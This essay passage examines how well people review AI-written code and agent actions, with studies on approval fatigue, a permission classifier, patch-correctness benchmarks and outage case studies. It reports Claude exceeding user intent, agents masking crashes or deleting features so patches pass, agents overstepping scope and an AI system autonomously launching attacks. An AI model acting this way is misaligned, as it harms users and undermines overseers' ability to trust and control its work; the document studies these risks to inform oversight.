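Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining a decision to ask its users fewer questions, so independent researchers should repeat the experiment. The testers also worked in an environment where a bad command could not destroy anything they cared about. People would probably be more careful with their own company's database, but that seems very unlikely to close the whole gap.

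The classifier also does worse on less obvious cases. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It often identified the missed actions as dangerous but wrongly treated them as approved by the user. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to finish, so these habits don't necessarily mean that people trust the agent.

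Reading approval prompts more carefully would not always catch errors. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script would damage files.

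In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its plans. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Another remedy is to ask people fewer but more important questions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some probably just wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they caught, but they were clearly reading the plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. The user then has to rely on the agent to stay within the plan.

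### Experiments on judging an AI's work

Approving a command takes seconds, but a code reviewer may spend an hour on a change, so we can infer little about curl's maintainers from the 13.6% catch rate. Other experiments used tasks more like the maintainers' work.

An earlier study, from medicine, shows how strongly a suggestion can influence experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions improving accuracy, since these figures don't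 show how the radiologists would have done alone.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with code. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants moved on when they were satisfied with the code.

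Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five, so a project can't find its weak reviews by asking reviewers how confident they are.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The longer time includes repairing the defect, and some people may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught the rest with five more minutes.

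A visible failure made people more alert, though the effect may not have lasted. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the tests had failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it. An experiment gives less reason to expect this extra care. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers rated four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings, but the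 engineers rated the same code higher when it was labeled as a senior engineer's.

This suggests that admitting to AI use may not count against developers, but also that a label alone won't make reviewers look harder. Some of the engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, until the researchers required at least one. In another experiment, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The AI label again made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex.

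Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not solve the problem either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time.

Security analysts face an even harder version of this task. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) says that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that almost none are real break-ins. If ten analysts shared 20,000 alerts over an eight-hour day, each alert would get about 14 seconds. Because dismissing an alert would nearly always be correct, an analyst could very easily dismiss a real break-in too.

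### What people still catch

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues can also support the case for human review. Every hidden defect had passed the automated tests, so a project that relied on those tests alone would have accepted all 71. Participants, mostly intermediate programmers working on unfamiliar code, stopped 28 of them. The rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though each of these groups had only six or seven people. Maintainers who have worked on a project for years may do better still.

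Participants also improved after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, catching 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and reviewers at work seldom get such prompt feedback on what they missed.

Reviewers still scrutinize at least some AI-written code. At the company with the doubling target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author in the same month, and spent about 20% longer in review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from people. Comment counts show that reviewers were paying attention, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewers caught.

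### A model of the errors that get through

Suppose a team receives *n* changes a week, a share *r* of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors. The number of errors that get through is

*n* × *r* × (1 − *d*).

More changes can hurt twice, because they increase *n* and leave less time for each review, which lowers *d*. To put numbers on this, suppose a reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a change catches an error with probability

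*d* = 1 − e^(−*t*/20).

A reviewer would then catch 26% of errors in six minutes, 45% in 12 and 78% in 30. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical. The team has 40 hours a week for review, and 5% of changes contain an error. A simple check, such as whether the change touches memory handling or passwords, marks 15% of changes as high-risk, and these contain 60% of the errors.

| Arrangement | Changes read | Minutes each | Errors passed | High-risk errors passed |
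|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 changes, read all | 200 | 12 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 400 changes, read all | 400 | 6 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 400 changes, read all 60 high-risk ones and 20 random others | 80 | 30 | 10.3 | 2.7 |

When the number of changes doubles, the number of errors that get through rises 2.7-fold. At that load, carefully reviewing one change in five lets through 30% fewer errors than a quick look at everything, and 70% fewer high-risk errors, even though nobody reads the other 320 changes.

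The mixed arrangement does better only if the team can tell which changes are riskier. If the team picked its 80 changes at random, about 16.9 errors would get through, more than if it had skimmed everything. In this model, the first few minutes of a review catch the most errors, so splitting 30 minutes between two equally risky changes catches more than spending it all on one. For the mixed arrangement to beat skimming everything, the changes marked as high-risk have to contain at least 29% of the errors, or about six of the 20.

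The result also depends on how the chance of catching an error rises with review time. If a reviewer needed ten minutes to understand a change, skimming every change for six minutes would catch nothing, and fully reviewing even a random sample would do better. This may be true of complicated code, where a reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that a patch looks tidy but not that it is correct.

If reviewers skipped the 20 random changes and spent all their time on the high-risk ones, they would have 40 minutes for each and let through 9.6 errors instead of 10.3. But without the random sample, the team would never learn whether its rule for spotting risk still worked. Over ten weeks of sampling, it would read 200 supposedly low-risk changes and should find three or four errors. If it found fifteen, it would know that dangerous changes were being misclassified as low-risk. Random checks also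 make it harder for someone to slip in malicious code by making it look routine.

The team could measure *d* directly by planting known errors in test changes and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Before the code reached users, the team would have to remove any planted errors that reviewers had approved. The team would learn far more from this test than from its approval rate or revert rate.

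Some developers already divide their attention in a similar way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier handle approvals for all his own coding but checks Claude's actions himself when it reviews a colleague's pull request for him. For companies, He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

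Sampling suits proposed changes better than vulnerability reports. If curl's maintainers left four in five reports unread, the flaws they described would stay in the code, and the reporters could still publish them.

### Responsibility and knowledge of the code

Defenders of full review can reply that it also makes someone answerable for a change. One developer in *AI Where It Matters* (2025) refused to hand the final review to AI because "my approval puts my name on it". In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share who did so for a human-written one. A team also needs someone who understands the code well enough to repair it later.

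Open-source projects have started to write such concerns into their rules. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the AI policies of 67 prominent projects and communities in *To Ban or not to Ban?*. Some ban AI-generated contributions, some allow them but hold the contributor responsible for the result, and others apply the same quality standards to everyone. In one dispute, a member of the committee that leads Node.js submitted 19,000 lines he had generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers backed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. At ten lines a minute, one person would need almost 32 hours to read a change of that size.

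Reviewers also learn how the software works by reading other people's changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analysed what practitioners write about the subject, describes a vicious circle in which too much AI-generated code leads people to review it superficially, so they learn less about the code and become worse at reviewing it. In the model, a team that skims this year would have a lower *d* next year, even with the same number of minutes per change.

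This is a good objection to sampling, because the team in the example would leave 320 changes a week unread. If agents had written them, perhaps nobody would understand them. The team could reduce this problem by rotating the sample among its members and asking whoever submits a change to explain how it works, though both would take time.

A reviewer who approves every change after a glance learns little about the code. Holding that reviewer responsible gives the company someone to blame, but it doesn't make the code safer unless the reviewer also has the time to check changes and the authority to reject them.

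Many open-source projects lack even this much review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster than core members did, the reverse of what happened with pull requests written without AI. Reviewing newcomers' changes should teach the most, both to the newcomers and to the maintainers who will have to look after the code.

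Maintainers learn the code by reading changes, and they need that knowledge most when someone reports a serious flaw. curl's team confirmed the HTTP/2 vulnerability within hours. A team that had spent the previous year approving changes without reading them would probably have taken longer.

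## When an unreviewed fix costs less than a late one

Tools with limited authority can do much of the work that comes before a decision, which relieves overloaded reviewers without letting software act on its own. Letting software act without review is worth the risk only when waiting for a person would do more harm than the mistakes that person would catch. This is often true when an intruder is spreading through a network, but seldom when a new patch is waiting for a maintainer.

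### Where relief requires delegated authority

| Step | What would relieve people | Does this need delegated authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering reports | A tool groups duplicates and moves doubtful reports to the back of the queue | No, unless the tool closes reports that nobody has read |
| Validating reports | A tool runs the reproducer and gathers evidence about who could trigger the fault | No |
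| Drafting a patch | A tool writes a patch and tests it on a copy of the code | No |
| Merging | A tool presents the patch with its test results, so a maintainer can review it faster | No for a faster review, yes for skipping it |
| Releasing | A tool builds the packages and drafts the advisory, and a maintainer publishes them | No |
| Installing | Machines install new versions by themselves | Yes, but only to install what the vendor has released |
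| Containing an attack | Security software isolates a machine or blocks traffic | Yes, if the intruder moves faster than an analyst can respond |

A tool that only suggests fixes can already help a great deal. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI* (2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says customers using a suggestion-only version of Autofix cleared their security backlogs at four times the rate of people working alone. GitHub sells this tool, though, and faster fixing does not show that the fixes were right. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches have taken maintainers more effort to review than they were worth, so a drafting tool saves time only if it holds back its bad patches.

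Bounded tools can save only so much time. Suppose a maintainer spends eight hours on each vulnerability checking the report and writing the fix, then two more on the final review. A 40-hour week covers four vulnerabilities. Tools that halve the eight hours raise that to almost seven, and letting an agent merge the patches unread would raise it to ten. If ten vulnerabilities arrive every week, a maintainer who reads every patch has to leave about three of them waiting. Whether that is better than merging them unread depends on how dangerous the flaws are and how often the patches are wrong.

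The case for automating installation is stronger than the case for automating merging, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. According to the Hindustan Times article *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google reported in November 2026 that it had found an AI system that compared website software before and after security fixes, wrote attacks and launched them at sites that had not updated, all without a person's approval. If a project reviews a fix in private, attackers learn nothing from the delay. Once the fix is public, each day a user goes without it is more dangerous than before. Projects should therefore review fixes before publishing them, and users should let their machines update soon afterwards.

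### Comparing a bad fix with a late one

Reviewing a security patch that is otherwise ready to release prevents *d* × *e* × *D* of damage on average, where *e* is the chance that the patch is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful patches that a review catches, and *D* is the damage that a harmful patch does.

The review itself costs *c*. It also delays the patch by *T* days, during which attackers may exploit the flaw. If the chance of this is *h* per day and a successful attack causes a loss of *L*, the delay costs about *h* × *T* × *L*. The review is worth the wait when

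*d* × *e* × *D* > *c* + *h* × *T* × *L*.

This example uses *e* = 5%, *d* = 80%, *c* = $2,000 and *L* = $2 million. These figures, like the rest of the table, are only illustrative.

| Situation | *h* per day | *T* | *D* | Damage prevented | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack unlikely | 0.1% | 14 days | $1 million | $40,000 | $30,000 | Review |
| Attack likely | 1% | 14 days | $1 million | $40,000 | $282,000 | Release now |
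| Attack unlikely, staged rollout | 0.1% | 14 days | $100,000 | $4,000 | $30,000 | Release now |
| Attack likely, quick review | 1% | 1 day | $1 million | $40,000 | $22,000 | Review |

A staged rollout sends the patch to a small group of machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. In the example, it cuts the damage from a bad patch to $100,000, so review is no longer worth a two-week wait even when an attack is unlikely.

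At a daily risk of 1%, review is worthwhile as long as it takes less than about two days. Projects can often review fixes for their most urgent flaws that quickly by postponing other work, as curl did with the HTTP/2 vulnerability. A project that can review an urgent patch in a day has much less reason to let an agent merge it unreviewed.

Defenders can also reduce the risk while they wait for review. A firewall rule that stopped nine out of ten attacks would lower the daily risk from 1% to 0.1% and make even the two-week review worthwhile. The firewall would block attacks without human approval, but a person would still review the new code.

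Even a 0.1% daily risk of exploitation is high for an ordinary flaw. It adds up to about 31% over a year, whereas attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities at all. Spread over one year, that share is a risk of about 0.015% a day. At that rate, the two-week wait for review costs about $6,200, which is much less than shipping the fix unreviewed would cost, unless a staged rollout has already limited the damage a bad fix could do.

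The rule leaves out several things that matter in practice. The $2,000 might cover a reviewer's pay, but if the queue is full, the review also delays every report behind it. A maintainer who skips a review saves time, but users may be the ones harmed if the patch is bad. The rule also assumes a constant daily risk, although the risk can jump when someone leaks the flaw, and nobody knows in advance how high it is.

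### How often AI-written patches are wrong

The 5% in the example is optimistic for AI-written patches that have passed only basic tests. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 11 AI agents to fix 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the code, an input that triggered the flaw and the resulting crash report. The researchers then ran each project's own tests, related inputs that should no longer cause a crash, and harmless inputs whose output should match that of a correctly repaired version.

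The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but passed all the checks in 59.2%. Of the 207 patches that stopped the crash, 81 (39%) failed a stricter check. Zhang and colleagues, checking by hand, found a similar share of wrong patches from an early 2025 model, but the two sets of flaws differ too much for this comparison to show whether agents have improved.

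About half of the 81 failures came from agents that added a check near the crash without fixing its cause. An older set of tasks includes an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's arguments into a list, so another part of the program that expected a list read the wrong memory and crashed. The agent added a check where the crash happened, which stopped that crash. But the compiler still made the same mistake, and similar code elsewhere could still read the wrong memory.

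Other agents stopped the input from causing a crash by removing useful features. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, one agent deleted the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

Shen and colleagues chose bugs whose cause was not where the program crashed, so agents probably do better on ordinary bugs. More money would not have helped much on the hard ones, since raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's success rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

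Easier tests can also make the agents look more capable than they are. On the older set of 300 tasks, Codex stopped the crash in 97.3%, but 22% of its patches were nearly identical to fixes that developers had already published, which it may have learned in training. To keep agents from reusing memorized fixes, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

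When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed every check, including the stricter ones, they found that 7.1% still left part of the cause unfixed. A real project would also struggle to run the stricter checks, because they compare each patch with a correct one. As *DeepDiff* (2026) points out, nobody has a correct patch when the flaw is new.

Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, found even more failures when they had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six known vulnerabilities. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, 26% fixed the flaw completely, and 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved. Another 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, 2.3% introduced a new security problem, and 2.2% did both.

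These results come from only six vulnerabilities, which the researchers picked as "high-impact, high-complexity", according to CyberScoop. In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, the researchers also accept criticism that their cost limits and default settings may have made the tools perform worse.

When the models received correct guidance about the flaw, 65% of their patches succeeded, compared with 15.2% when the guidance was incorrect. A maintainer who spends an hour finding the cause before the tool starts may therefore save more time than one who only reads the finished patch.

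Maintainers also reject many AI-written changes that have nothing to do with security. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes and would have refused to merge about half of those that passed the tests. The original report, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, warns that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, whereas a human developer would. A maintainer may also reject a change that is harmless but badly written, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of *e*.

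### Putting those failures into the rule

A patch can be wrong because it breaks something, which causes the damage *D*, or because it leaves the flaw open. In the second case, it may break nothing, but releasing it early doesn't protect users, so waiting for a review harms them less than the rule assumes.

In 1Password's figures, about 25% of the patches changed the program's behaviour or added a flaw, and about 52% left the original flaw exploitable. If *e* is 25%, review prevents about $197,000 of damage in the example with a $1 million accident. At a daily risk of 1%, the cost of a two-week wait falls from $282,000 to about $138,000, because about half of the patches would not have closed the flaw anyway, so review is the better choice even though an attack is likely.

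That conclusion depends on how many of the behaviour changes are harmful. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined AI-written patches that passed their tests but behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and found that 28.6% were certainly incorrect. If only that share of 1Password's behaviour changes were harmful, *e* would be about 10%, review would prevent about $82,000 of damage, and releasing at once would cost less. But 28.6% is a minimum, and when Shen and colleagues read 18 Codex patches that had failed only the comparison of outputs, they found that all 18 were wrong.

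At a daily risk of 0.1%, review is clearly the better choice with either value of *e*, since the wait costs less than $16,000. The reviewer may also notice an incomplete patch and have someone finish it, a benefit the calculation leaves out. However, an incomplete patch can still block the known attack, so releasing it early may be worth more than the calculation assumes.

Incomplete patches are particularly dangerous when nobody knows they are incomplete. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) tested AI-written patches for Java programs and found that 10.3% kept the program working but left it insecure. Users who install such a patch think they are safe, even though attackers can read it to learn where to look for the vulnerability.

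### What a bad update can cost

The largest warning about *D* comes from an update unrelated to AI-written patches. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new settings to its security software on Windows computers to gather information about possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The settings made the software read memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check for this kind of content had a bug and let the faulty settings through, as Digital Watch's *CrowdStrike blames quality control bug for faulty update* explains.

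A faulty CrowdStrike update made more than 8 million computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand because a machine that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a correction. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

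The rule would have favoured caution here. The update gathered information and did not close a hole that attackers were using, so waiting a day would probably have done customers very little harm. If CrowdStrike had sent it to only 1% of the 8 million computers that crashed, about 80,000 would have crashed. The company has since added tests and further deployment stages, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

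The case also shows the rule's most serious omission, which is that damage can grow faster than the number of machines that break. The rule uses average losses, but one bad update can break millions of machines at the same time. A hospital can switch to another computer if one breaks, but if they all break together, it may have to cancel operations while its technicians repair them.

Using one AI model for several jobs could cause similar trouble. If the same model writes a patch, reviews it and writes its tests, it may make the same mistake each time. Thousands of projects that rely on that model could also merge the same kind of faulty fix in the same week.

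Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for websites, had a brief outage in December 2025 while responding to a dangerous flaw in React, a tool for building websites. It was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could inspect, to catch more attacks. A second change, which switched off an internal testing tool, reached the whole network at once and triggered the outage, according to Cyber Daily's *Cloudflare's own goal briefly disrupts more than a quarter of its web* (2025).

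The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic but lasted only about 25 minutes, according to TechInformed. Cloudflare could reverse the change on its own servers without having to repair its customers' machines. Its engineers had good reason to hurry, since the React flaw had the highest possible severity score. But the change that caused the outage was a side task, and a gradual rollout would have given them a chance to notice the problem. Cloudflare is now tightening its rollout controls and improving its emergency procedures, according to Converge Digest.

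### Conditions for letting a tool act

Before giving a tool authority, defenders should find out how quickly they can undo its actions. An analyst can reconnect an isolated laptop in minutes, but restoring a deleted database may take days and requires a good backup. A maintainer can revert a merged patch, but if the flaw was secret, attackers will still know whatever they learned from the patch. An agent allowed to merge harmless changes in public should therefore not be allowed to merge fixes for secret flaws.

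A staged rollout helps most when failures are common and easy to see. If a patch crashes one machine in a thousand, there is only a 63% chance of at least one crash in a first group of 1,000 machines. With 5,000 machines, the chance is over 99%. The first group also has to resemble the rest, or a problem that affects only older systems may go unnoticed. But a staged rollout is unlikely to reveal that a patch has left a second way to exploit the flaw, because nothing crashes until an attacker finds it.

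Waiting between stages also leaves most machines unprotected. In the example with a 1% daily risk, a one-day pause costs up to $20,000. If nobody reviews the patch, the staged rollout reduces the expected cost of a bad patch from $50,000 to $5,000. The one-day pause is therefore worth it, but a three-day pause would not be.

Because AI agents exceeded their permitted scope in 2026, their permissions should cover only the task at hand. For example, an agent that updates a project's dependencies does not need permission to publish a release. It also should not be able to change the tests its patches must pass or the limits on its own authority. The access control system has to enforce these limits, since an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

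Someone also has to answer for what the tool does. Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide what to merge. That division is clear as long as a person at the customer's company decides what to merge. If the company lets an agent merge the fixes, it should name the person who chose the agent's limits, receives its alerts and can switch it off. That person needs enough time for this work, and someone has to take over at night if the agent is running then.

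Teams can start the agent on a small class of low-risk changes and extend its authority as evidence accumulates. Oliveira recommends expanding automated repair only when it has reduced exposure to serious flaws without causing unacceptable new problems. He would judge this by counting the serious flaws that remain in the code and the new ones that reach users, because closing alerts faster does not necessarily make software safer.

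The team also needs its own estimate of *e*, which it can get by reading a random sample of the patches the agent has merged. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% are harmful, it would have to read 59 of them carefully and find none harmful. It should repeat this when the vendor changes the model, because the new model may make different mistakes.
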